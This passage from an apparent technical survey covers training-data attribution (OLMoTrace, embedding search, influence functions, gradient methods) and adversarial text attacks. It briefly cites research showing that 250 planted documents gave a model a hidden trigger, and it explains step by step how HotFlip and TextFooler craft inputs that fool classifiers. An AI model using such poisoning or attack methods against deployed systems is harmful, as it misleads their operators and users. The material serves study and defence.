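|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
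| 15 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 120 | 53.4 | 95.4 |
| 240 | 59.1 | 98.2 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace scored highest only on the shortest fragments, where a name rarely appears often enough for the test to replace it. On fragments of 60 tokens, about the length of a small but complete function, the hybrid scored twice as high as OLMoTrace.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the hybrid's scores match those from a test in which the researchers altered only half the fragments, whereas they describe OLMoTrace's fragments as altered. This probably matters little, since the hybrid's average fell by only 1.5 points when they doubled the chance of replacing each name. More importantly, they give no OLMoTrace scores for unaltered code, which would show how much of the loss comes from renaming. The collection of 100,000 pieces of code is also tiny next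 to a real training set, where every short phrase has many more matches.

An embedding search handles changed wording better than exact matching does, but it is less precise about facts. Steerling-8B's search uses one vector for a chunk of about 150 tokens, so a single date or name has little effect on it. For a passage that dates the Space Needle to 1962, the nearest chunks could include a travel guide that describes the tower without a date, or a history of a different world's fair. A user looking for the source of the date might not find it in any of them. The search also returns the nearest chunks however distant they are, so a full list of results doesn't mean that the training data contains anything close. With exact matching, the user can be certain that the highlighted words are in the data, except where the system has merged highlights.

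### Access to the data, and what it exposes

Both methods require the training data, which most developers don't publish. Ai2 names Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as other models with public training data. Willison adds that outsiders can't audit a model's training data if its developer has released only the weights, and cites Anthropic research in which 250 planted documents were enough to give a large model a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour.

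A developer that keeps its training data secret could still run the search and show users the results. OLMoTrace needs only the text of the response and the training data, so it would work for any model. Google's Gemini app has a feature that looks similar, but Liu and colleagues note that it searches the current web. A match doesn't show that the page was in Gemini's training data.

Developers may hesitate to make training data searchable because a search could reveal copyrighted books or articles. Gurioli and colleagues built their hybrid partly so that programmers could find the author and licence of code that a model had reproduced. This helps authors and anyone trying to respect a licence, but a company facing a copyright claim may not welcome it.

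Private information is a harder problem because the people it describes have usually not agreed to its use. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace makes personal data, toxic text and copyrighted material in the training set easier to find. Ai2's data was already public, but few people can search billions of documents on their own equipment. With OLMoTrace, someone could ask the model to repeat a person's name and a few likely phrases, then trace the reply and read the documents around each match. OLMoTrace's second step may make this easier, since it favours rare tokens, which surnames and street names often contain.

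## Whether the retrieved examples caused the output

A training document can match an output word for word, or have almost the same vector, and still have made no difference to it. To show that it did, someone would have to train the model again without the document and compare the two outputs. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, write the effect of a training example z as

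effect(z, q) = ‖f(q; θ) − f(q; θ₋z)‖

where q is the prompt with its response, f is the model's output, θ stands for the weights after normal training and θ₋z for the weights after training without z.

Nobody can retrain a large language model once for each of its documents. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews other problems with the comparison. Two training runs on the same data differ a little because of random choices such as the order of the examples, and this noise can hide the effect of one document. Removing one document also shows nothing if others teach the same thing. If a training set contains 40 copies of a poem, the model can probably still recite it after training on 39, even though it learned the poem from the 40 copies together.

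### Estimates that avoid retraining

Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in 2017, use only the trained model to estimate what removing an example would do. The usual formula is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example z, and ∇L(q) is the gradient of the loss on the output under study, q. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Without z they no longer cancel, and the weights settle at a new point roughly H⁻¹∇L(z) away. Multiplying this shift by ∇L(q) gives the change in the loss on q, so a positive result means that z had made the output more likely.

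The formula assumes that training stopped at a minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Training usually stops earlier, and large networks have directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards. Developers compensate by adding a constant to the curvature, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite findings that such fixes change what the formula estimates.

Most of the computing resources go to the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every weight. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) puts its size at about 12 petabytes for BERT, a small model by current standards. Programs therefore approximate it. One common approximation, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of the Hessian with two small matrices. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, this means storing 8.4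 million numbers instead of 17.6 trillion.

Even so, Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 graphics processors to score 100,000 documents for one prompt, using a refined version called EK-FAC and a model with a billion parameters. At that rate, scoring a billion documents for 1,000 prompts would take more than five years on 1,024 newer processors. (They estimate about 20 days, but their own figures give roughly a hundred times that.)

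A cheaper method leaves out H and multiplies the two gradients directly:

gradient product(z, q) = ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

A training step on example z moves the weights slightly against ∇L(z), so the dot product of ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) estimates how much that step lowered the loss on the output q. TracIn, a well-known version of this method, sums the dot products over several checkpoints. Many versions use cosine similarity instead, so that examples with very large gradients don't rank highest for every output.

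RepSim, short for representation similarity, is cheaper still. It takes the hidden state of the last token in the final layer for both texts and compares the two vectors, usually by their cosine. It is therefore a nearest-neighbour search on one particular choice of vector, and it makes no use of the loss. *Influcoder*, by Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), includes timings for scoring 10,000 training examples with Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters:

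| Method | What it computes for each example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | One run forward through the model | 4 minutes |
| Gradient similarity | One run forward and one backward | 23 minutes |
| DataInf, an approximate influence function | The same, plus an estimate of the curvature | 84 minutes |

RepSim's vectors are also easier to store and search, which the table doesn't show. Each vector has a few thousand numbers and can go directly into a nearest-neighbour index. A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so storing millions of gradients requires compressing them first.

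### A case with two weights

The nearest training text and the most influential one can differ, as a small example shows. Suppose a model represents each text by two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and predicts a score of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Training on five texts, with half the squared error as the loss, gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 4. The model predicts 6 for the user's new text at (2, 1).

| Text | Position | Correct score | Predicted score | Distance from the new text | Gradient product | Influence estimate | True change after removal |
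|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0, 1) | 7 | 4 | 2.00 | −3 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| D | (0, 1) | 7 | 4 | 2.00 | −3 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| E | (0, 2) | 5 | 8 | 2.24 | 6 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The last three columns concern the predicted score for the new text, so the gradient of that prediction replaces ∇L(q). A is the nearest neighbour, and would also be nearest by cosine or inner product. But training without A gives exactly the same model, because B already fixes w₁ at 1. E is the farthest of the five examples but has the largest effect on the prediction. Without E, w₂ rises from 4 to 7 and the prediction rises from 6 to 9.

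E's estimated influence is its gradient product divided by 6, the curvature in the second direction. Dividing by the curvature accounts for how much other evidence there is. If the training set also had 100 texts at (0, 1) with a correct score of 4, the weights and gradient products would stay the same, but the curvature would be 106 and E's estimated influence would fall to 0.06.

The estimate has the right sign and order here but is far too small for E, because removing one of three texts that determine a weight is not a small change. It can also fail completely. If B were missing, only A would determine w₁. The model would still predict A perfectly, so A's gradient and estimated influence would still be zero, even though removing A would leave w₁ undetermined. The estimate may fail in a similar way for language models that have memorised a fact from one document.

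### What the early comparisons counted as correct

Rajani and colleagues had removed the training examples that appeared most often among neighbours, but not the neighbours of one particular prediction. Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran this more direct test a year later. They trained BERT classifiers on film reviews (SST-2) and on natural language inference (MNLI). For each of 50 test texts, they removed the 50 or 500 training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the classifier, and recorded how far the probability of its original prediction fell. The average falls were:

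| Examples removed | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Nearest by Euclidean distance | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Nearest by cosine | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Highest by influence function | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Highest by gradient product | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

This is good evidence that a large group of neighbours can affect a classifier's prediction. On the film reviews, similarity did about as well as the gradient methods. On MNLI, it did better when the researchers removed 50 examples and worse when they removed 500.

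The methods compared were more alike than they appear, however, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues computed gradients only for the last layer in this test. For that layer, the gradient product of two examples is the inner product of their hidden states multiplied by a factor that depends on the model's errors. The gradient methods therefore used much the same similarity measure, with an extra weight. Using the top five layers took about five minutes per test text, compared with under a hundredth of a second for the last layer.

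They also tested whether each method could find the cause of a known kind of mistake. Some classifiers answer "entailment" because the premise and hypothesis share many words. For test pairs with this mistake, the researchers measured the word overlap between premise and hypothesis in the training example that each method ranked highest. The overlap averaged 0.56 for neighbours in BERT's own representation and 0.43 for influence functions, compared with 0.40 for random examples. Taking the cosine of the gradients raised the average for gradient methods to 0.55. Neighbours from a separate encoder, sentence-BERT, averaged 0.38 to 0.39, no higher than random examples, so they did not reveal the shortcut that the classifier had learned.

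Kazuaki Hanawa and colleagues had reached a similar view of the gradient methods in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020). They recommended the cosine between gradients because otherwise a few examples with very large gradients dominate the rankings. One of their tests, similar to the randomisation tests for salience maps, checks whether a method ranks the training examples differently when random weights replace the trained ones. Similarity passed this test easily in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' experiments.

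Tracing facts is a different task, in which a method succeeds if it finds the training sentences that state a fact. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model mT5 on sentences from Wikipedia, then tested each method on facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. A score of 100 means that a true source always ranked first. BM25, which doesn't use the model, scored 77.6. Hidden-state similarity scored 64.3, and TracIn scored 48.6, or 62.4 with checkpoints from before fine-tuning.

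The comparison favoured the losing methods. To save time, the researchers had them rank only a few hundred candidates, which always included the true sources, whereas BM25's result would be the same on the full set.

BM25 benefits when the question and the source use the same names. Akyürek and colleagues therefore built a second dataset of invented facts in which each entity has several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". BM25 scored 87.7 on this dataset, while TracIn scored 100 and hidden-state similarity 99.6. The model also had not been trained on the invented facts before, which helps the gradient methods, so wording was probably not the only reason BM25 fell behind.

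Neither result shows that removing the retrieved sentences would make the model forget the fact. A sentence counts as a correct answer if it states the fact, but a model could also have learned that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that gives his birthplace as Honolulu.

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) extended the comparison to two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Its tests included finding harmful training examples and tracing a planted trigger to its source. According to Kachler and colleagues, the paper found consistent problems with influence functions and attributed them partly to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹.

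### How far the rankings agree

Two 2026 studies test whether similarity and influence return the same examples, without first deciding which examples are correct. Anders and colleagues wrote 100 varied prompts with help from Google's Gemini and had six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters complete them. For each response, they then ranked the same 100,000 documents once by BM25 and once by the size of the influence EK-FAC estimated.

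On OLMo2-1B, the top-100 lists from EK-FAC and BM25 shared 11% of their documents. This is low for two methods meant to serve the same purpose, but unrelated rankings would share only 0.1%. Agreement ranged from almost complete to none, depending on the prompt. When the plain gradient product replaced EK-FAC, the overlap fell to 1%, so the better influence estimates agreed more with BM25.

For a prompt about opening locked doors, BM25's third result was a document about Scrum, a method of managing software projects. The influence ranking put that document 9,772nd, so in this case at least, it corrected an obvious mistake.

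Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34% were in the top 1,000 by influence, while 28% of the top 100 by influence were in BM25's top 1,000. This gap is small, but it is wider for the top 20,000, where the figures are about 80% and 65%. One plausible reason is that documents that share words with a response tend to have at least some influence on it, while an influential document can be worded quite differently.

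Anders and colleagues didn't retrain any model, so their study can't show which ranking is more accurate. The 100,000 documents are also a tiny part of a modern training set and probably don't include the ones that mattered most to a given response.

Schoenegger and Roth found less agreement. Their 12 scoring methods fall into four kinds, based on gradients, hidden states or attention, separate encoders, and word overlap. They scored 1,000 random training texts for each fine-tuned model. Methods of the same kind usually ranked two texts in the same order, and only these methods predicted each other's rankings with consistently more than 75% accuracy. Between methods of different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only for word overlap paired with a separate encoder. Gradient scores and encoder scores had almost no rank correlation. The pattern was similar for all seven base models they fine-tuned.

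The full rankings from the influence function and the plain gradient product had almost no correlation, yet each method predicted the other's pairwise choices well. The pairwise test may be too easy to pass, because it fits a separate weight for every test text and the weight can be negative. A method that put every pair in the wrong order would therefore count as a perfect predictor.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Anders and colleagues looked for overlap among the top-ranked documents out of 100,000. Schoenegger and Roth mostly compared how methods rank randomly chosen texts, most of which probably have little to do with the test text. Two methods could pick the same top documents but rank the rest differently. The studies also used different stages of training, since Schoenegger and Roth examined only fine-tuning, in which the model learns styles of answering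 as well as facts. They say they measured agreement, not accuracy.

### Invented facts and the failure of gradient methods

Testing which method is right requires outputs with known causes. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, created these by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on made-up facts. One set of documents teaches that an invented function always returns the same value, such as f2 returning v2. Another set teaches arbitrary rules, such as which queue stalled vehicles go to. The model could only have learned these facts from the new documents, and the test questions use a format that never appears in them.

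The researchers could then change one feature of the training set at a time. They stated each fact in 1 to 50 differently worded documents and sometimes added distractors, which copy the format of the test question but are about a different function. When 50 documents stated a fact, they counted how many of them appeared in a method's top 50 results.

BM25 did well throughout, and RepSim did badly. TRAK, a gradient method that compresses the gradients, found about 90% of the documents when each fact had one document and under 10% when each had 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Most other gradient methods never exceeded 35%. With distractors, TRAK found almost nothing, and on the queue rules no gradient method exceeded 32%.

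Yu and colleagues traced the failure to two choices that most gradient methods share. The first is the loss. For a token to which the model gives probability p, the standard loss is −log p. They replaced it with −log[p/(1 − p)], the negative log-odds. The two gradients are related by

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

When the model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1 for the token that states it. At p = 0.99, the standard gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient, so the token contributes almost nothing to the document's score. Similarly, in the two-weight case without B, A had no estimated influence because the model predicted it perfectly.

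The second choice is to average scores over the whole document. Only a few tokens contain the fact, so the scores of the others obscure theirs. Yu and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring tokens, usually ten. With 50 documents per fact and distractors present, the plain gradient product found 1% of the right documents. Keeping ten tokens alone raised this to 30%, changing the loss alone raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Averaged over all settings, the two changes together improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

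In one document about a queue rule, the standard loss put the highest scores on the wrong words. These were the names of items, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Under the log-odds loss, the words for the outcome scored highest, and the document ranked 12th.

The new loss also did well in a retraining test. Yu and colleagues used the Wikipedia facts from Akyürek and colleagues' study, removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. If a method has found the real causes, the model should get more of the facts wrong. With the most documents removed, the fall in accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK, from 7% to 23% for the gradient product and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. The last two figures include both changes. This is some of the strongest evidence that gradient methods can find documents a model depends on. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference in this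 test, and the best number to keep is hard to choose when the true causes are unknown.

BM25 succeeds partly because of the experiment's design. A name like "f2" appears in few documents apart from the ones that teach the fact, and BM25 gives rare words more weight. Yu and colleagues conclude from RepSim's failure that final representations lack useful information for this task, but they tested only the last token's vector, and a document can state the fact in the middle and end on something else. Their result is therefore little evidence about averaged vectors or earlier layers.

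Kachler and colleagues' results show how much the order of the methods depends on the task. They hid 66 toxic examples among 10,000 training examples and scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which random guessing would give about 0.007:

| Method | Finding toxic examples | Finding examples that state a fact (share found in the top 50) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.29 | 35% |
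| RepSim | 0.40 | 38% |
| Separate encoder | 0.54 | 28% |
| Gradient similarity | 0.63 | 49% |
| DataInf | 0.15 | 47% |

BM25 was much worse than gradient similarity at finding toxic text and also worse at finding facts. The separate encoder was better than RepSim at finding toxic text but worse at finding facts. DataInf, the only method in the table that corrects for curvature, was the worst at finding toxic text, so a formula closer to the theory doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

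### Deleting the evidence before pretraining

Fine-tuning on a small set of new facts is much simpler than pretraining, in which millions of texts may each contribute a little. Sindlinger and colleagues studied pretraining with GPT-2-type models small enough to train twice. They trained the first model on the full data and the second on the same data without any of the sentences they could find with a certain property. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences, as a group, made the difference on these questions. They then checked whether influence functions, applied to the first model, ranked these sentences highly.

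The properties were four points of English grammar and a collection of facts. To focus on the property itself, the researchers scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct answer minus its influence on an incorrect one, for example "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself". The share of the top ten sentences that had the property varied widely:

| Property | Best influence method |
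|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions like "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a general collection of texts | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% |

BM25 scored 100% on "himself" and "herself", matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on the rest. It did poorly on facts partly because the researchers subtracted each sentence's score for the wrong answer from its score for the correct one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country name, so after the subtraction BM25 picks any sentence about France. It improved substantially when they ranked sentences by the correct answer alone.

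Most of the highly ranked sentences without the full grammatical property had a related one, and a model may learn something about "The boy hurt himself" from a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee". A low percentage is therefore hard to interpret, because it may reflect a bad estimate or a real influence that the researchers had not planned for.

The facts were the hardest to trace. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things a fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame these fragments on scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

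Removing the evidence for a fact from the training data also often failed to remove the model's knowledge of it. The full model trained on the general collection knew about 113 of the 601 facts that its data supported. The reduced model, trained without the sentences that named both halves of each fact, lost 52 of those 113. For Wikipedia, the reduced model lost 261 of about 660 known facts. More than half of the known facts therefore survived in each case, perhaps because the filters missed some sentences or because the model could guess from related ones. A search tool may therefore show a user a sentence stating a fact that the model could have learned without it.

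K-FAC was the most consistent of the three influence methods, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest. The models were small, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each only once, so some differences may be due to chance.

### Whether to shortlist by similarity

If computing influence for every document takes too much computation, a tool could use a quick search to pick candidates and compute influence only for those. Anders and colleagues propose this for systems like OLMoTrace, which already ranks documents by BM25. Schoenegger and Roth advise against combining different kinds of methods this way. When a method is too slow, they recommend replacing it with a faster one of the same kind, such as a simpler gradient method instead of an influence function.

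Anders and colleagues support their proposal with a small test. For each prompt, they compared the influence scores of BM25's top 100 documents with those of 100 random documents. A randomly chosen BM25 document had a higher influence score than one of the random documents 83% of the time. When they reversed the roles, an influential document had a higher BM25 score than a random one only 63% of the time.

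Based on the 83%, influence scores can sort a list that BM25 has already produced, and for the prompt about locked doors they would have moved the Scrum document far down. But the shortlist also has to contain the influential documents, and the 63% is the relevant figure for that. A BM25 shortlist of 1,000 documents would cut the computation in the influence step by 99%, but it would keep only 28 of the 100 most influential documents. A shortlist of 20,000 would keep about 65 and cut the computation by only 80%. The method can therefore improve the list a user sees, but it can't rule out that other documents mattered.

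Schoenegger and Roth's alternative would take a lot of computation, because even a simple gradient method needs a backward pass for every training document, although a developer could do this once and store compressed gradients. It is also unclear how well the gradient product would stand in for the influence function, since the two produced nearly uncorrelated full rankings in their study. Neither study tested a shortlist by retraining a model without the documents finally selected from it.

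As a third option, Kachler and colleagues compute gradient similarities for a sample of examples and train a small encoder to reproduce the ranking. The tool can then compare embeddings, which an ordinary nearest-neighbour index could search. On the toxicity test, the encoder scored 0.646, compared with 0.659 for LESS, the best gradient method. It took 126 seconds plus about four minutes of preparation, while LESS took 80 minutes. However, the encoder performs much worse on kinds of text it wasn't trained on, and it is trained to predict gradient similarity, not the effect of removing an example.

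### Claiming only similarity

Developers can also avoid the causal question by claiming only similarity. In the definitions behind Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues include a paragraph headed "Similarity not causation", which requires only that the model represent the retrieved training texts similarly to its output. This accurately describes what a neighbour search can show, and the same description would suit most tools that retrieve examples.

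Steerling-8B's search doesn't meet this more modest standard, though. Madsen and colleagues write that the similarity should come from the model's own representation rather than an outside measure, but Steerling-8B's index compares texts using a separate encoder's embeddings. Pezeshkpour and colleagues' result with sentence-BERT is a reason for caution, although their encoder was much older and they were looking for a shortcut in the data, not a related topic.

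Madsen and colleagues also suggest uses that need more than similarity, such as checking whether a model's answer draws on a company's private fine-tuning data or on what it learned in pretraining. A close match in the fine-tuning data wouldn't settle this, because the model might give the same answer without it. The company can often test this directly by putting the same question to the model as it was before fine-tuning, or by repeating the fine-tuning without the matching documents.

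## Editing inputs to test a model and to break it

Retraining a model to test an explanation can take days, but a user can edit an input and see the new prediction within seconds. An input edited for this purpose is called a counterfactual. An adversarial example must also make the model give a wrong answer where a person would still judge correctly. Changing "a good film" to "a bad film" gives a useful counterfactual, but it isn't an adversarial example if a sentiment classifier correctly answers "negative".

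### Generating variants

LIT has components called generators that create new datapoints from existing ones, and Tenney and colleagues name several of them. These invented examples show what each method might do with the review "a great film":

| Method | Possible result | Should the prediction change? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual edit | "a great film until the last hour" | The user decides |
| Word substitution | "a terrible film" | Yes, for this pair of words |
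| Back-translation | "a wonderful movie" | No |
| Retrieved neighbour | "a great cast in a dull film" | Depends on the neighbour's own label |
| HotFlip | "a decent film" | No, if the new word keeps the meaning |

Word substitution applies a fixed list of replacements, so a user can make the same swap in hundreds of reviews and count how many predictions change. It ignores context, so replacing "great" with "terrible" would turn "a great deal of violence" into "a terrible deal of violence".

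Back-translation uses software to translate the text into another language and back, which usually rewords it without changing the meaning. If the prediction changes, either the model is sensitive to wording or the translation introduced a mistake. The user has to read the new text to find out which.

Retrieved neighbours are real texts, so they read naturally. But they usually differ from the original in several ways at once, and if the model gets one wrong, the user can't tell which difference caused the error.

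### How HotFlip chooses a replacement

A person editing by hand tests one idea at a time. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced an attack on classifiers that estimates the effect of every possible replacement from a single gradient computation.

Let g be the gradient of the loss for the embedding of one word in the text. Replacing word a with word b changes that embedding from eₐ to e_b. If the loss kept changing at the rate the gradient gives, it would rise by

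score(a → b) = (e_b − eₐ) · g

Ebrahimi and colleagues write the same score differently. They represent each word as a list with one entry per vocabulary word, which is 1 for the word present and 0 for all others. Multiplying this list by the embedding table gives the word's embedding, so the derivative of the loss with respect to entry b is e_b · g. The score is the derivative for b minus the derivative for a.

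Suppose a classifier correctly labels "a good film" as positive. The embedding of "good" is (1, 0.5) and the gradient there is (−2, 1). With three invented candidates, the scores are:

| Replacement | Embedding | Change in embedding | Estimated change in loss | Cosine with "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | −1.0 | 0.99 |
| decent | (0.8, 0.9) | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.93 |
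| bad | (−1, 0.5) | (−2, 0) | 4.0 | −0.60 |

"Bad" has the highest score, but it also changes the correct label, so it can't produce an adversarial example. If the program accepts only words whose cosine similarity to the original word is at least 0.8, it chooses "decent".

One forward and one backward pass give the gradient g for every position in the text, whereas trying every replacement on the model would take about 600,000 runs for a 20-word sentence and a 30,000-word vocabulary. At any one position, eₐ · g is the same for all candidates, so the best replacement is the word whose embedding has the largest inner product with g. This makes HotFlip a nearest-neighbour search with g as the query.

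Like a gradient-based salience map, the estimate can be wrong, so a tool has to run the model on the edited text to check whether the replacement worked. To make several changes, HotFlip keeps a few of the best edited texts, recomputes the gradient for each and uses it to look for the next change.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a news classifier that reads individual characters. Changing the last letter of "mood" to "P" in one article changed the prediction from "World", at 57%, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. By changing up to 10% of an article's characters, HotFlip made the classifier give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles tested. The changes hardly affected people's labeling, with a median accuracy of 87.5% on the original articles and 85.7% on the altered ones.

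Changing a single character matters so much partly because it can move a word to a different part of the embedding space. When "local" became "loral", the closest words in the classifier's representation included "moral" and "coral".

Whole words were much harder to attack. For a sentiment classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original word and to be the same part of speech. They also excluded very common words and other forms of the same word. They found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. One was a negative review that described "Enigma" as a good name for a deliberately obtuse film, where changing "good" to "terrific" fooled the classifier.

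*OutFlip* (2021) uses the word-level method, with the same kinds of limits on similarity and part of speech, to generate examples of requests outside the range a system can handle.

### Substitutes from a word's neighbours

HotFlip needs gradients. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe, needs only the model's predictions and their probabilities. It works as follows:

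1. It removes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the prediction changes, as in a leave-one-out salience map. It then drops very common words from the list.
2. For the highest-ranked word, it retrieves up to 50 nearest neighbours by cosine and keeps those with the same part of speech.
3. It puts each candidate into the text and uses a separate encoder to compare the old and new versions. It discards any candidate that makes the two too dissimilar.
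4. If some of the remaining candidates change the prediction, it picks the one that leaves the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

In step 2, TextFooler uses word embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to move synonyms closer together and opposites farther apart. Ordinary embeddings often place "good" and "bad" close together because the two words appear in similar sentences.

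On SNLI, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%. It changed 18.5% of the words in texts that averaged eight words, and ran the model about 60 times per text. On single-sentence film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. In one successful attack on another classifier, TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally estranged from reality" to "fully estranged from reality".

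The ranking in step 1 made a large difference. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still got 59.2% of the SNLI pairs right. This is good evidence that leave-one-out, despite its faults, finds words the model depends on.

Examples that fooled one model often failed to fool another. Two older classifiers still scored 84% and 85% on film reviews altered to fool BERT, about five points below their usual accuracy. The SNLI examples transferred better, reducing the two other models tested to 55% and 58% accuracy. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which compares several attacks and includes human ratings, judges TextFooler the best overall but finds that its examples transfer worst. A successful attack of this kind may therefore reveal more about one model's quirks than about shared weaknesses.

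### How often the meaning survives

A changed prediction counts as a failure of the model only if the edited text still has the same correct label. Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 examples from each of two tasks. The labels for the edited and original texts agreed for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI pairs. In one faulty edit they report, a man who "shows" ransom money became a man who "testify" it. Other edits cause errors only in certain tasks. Changing "kid" to "girl" rarely affects the sentiment of a review, but in natural language inference it can turn an entailment into a neutral pair, because the kid might be a boy.

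The sentence encoder is meant to catch such errors, but Jin and colleagues found it insensitive on short texts. Removing this check barely changed the results on SNLI.

*AdvExpander* (2020) reports that, on a different task, people labelled only 71.5% of TextFooler's edited question pairs correctly, mostly because of poor synonyms. One edit turned "mechanical engineer" into "mechanised engineer".

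In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) objected to asking people whether an edited sentence was "similar" to the original, because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words matter. They instead asked whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale where 3 is "not sure" and 4 is "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those from an older attack that uses a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. For 50% of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the edited text than in the original.

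One edit changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label switched from positive to negative, and most readers would probably also call the edited phrase negative.

Morris and colleagues then tightened the checks. They used human ratings to choose the thresholds, which came out at 0.9 for the cosine between words and 0.98 for the cosine between sentences, and they rejected any edit that introduced a grammar error. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's own threshold for words as 0.7, although Morris and colleagues put it at 0.5. The stricter attack on BERT rarely succeeded:

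| | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Yelp reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, TextFooler | 86.6% | 85.0% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| Success rate, stricter checks | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5), TextFooler | 3.37 | 3.41 | 3.05 | not rated |
| Meaning preserved (1 to 5), stricter checks | 4.18 | 4.06 | 3.94 | not rated |

The threshold for words accounted for most of the drop. Removing it while keeping the other checks raised the success rate on SNLI from 7.2% to 69.8%.

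This isn't enough to conclude that BERT was robust, because checks this strict probably also reject many good paraphrases, and the attack tries only single-word synonyms. Some of the surviving examples are clear errors by the model. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

Using different checks also distorts comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic algorithm, but this was because TextFooler accepted worse edits. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same checks, the genetic algorithm did slightly better, though it needed more than 40 times as many runs of the model.

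The two groups also disagree about whether training on such examples helps. Jin and colleagues found that it raised BERT's accuracy under attack on film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%, but Morris and colleagues found no significant change.

### Real examples with a different label

A user can look for the closest real example with a different label instead of inventing a replacement. The What-If Tool, for instance, takes its counterfactuals from the loaded dataset. The user can then choose which edits to try based on the differences between the two examples.

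Two SNLI pairs from Rajani and colleagues' study make a good test case. They differ mainly in whether the man in the premise rides a motorcycle or a blue truck, and a user can turn one premise into the other a word at a time. If the model already switches to "contradiction" at "a blue motorcycle", it is reacting to the colour, as the study's BERT model appeared to do elsewhere.

Finding an edit that changes a model's prediction is easier to automate with images than with text, because images can be blended gradually and there is usually no sentence halfway between two others. One attack in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) moves an image gradually towards the average of a group of nearby training images with a different label, and stops as soon as the prediction changes.

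### Writers who can see the model's answers

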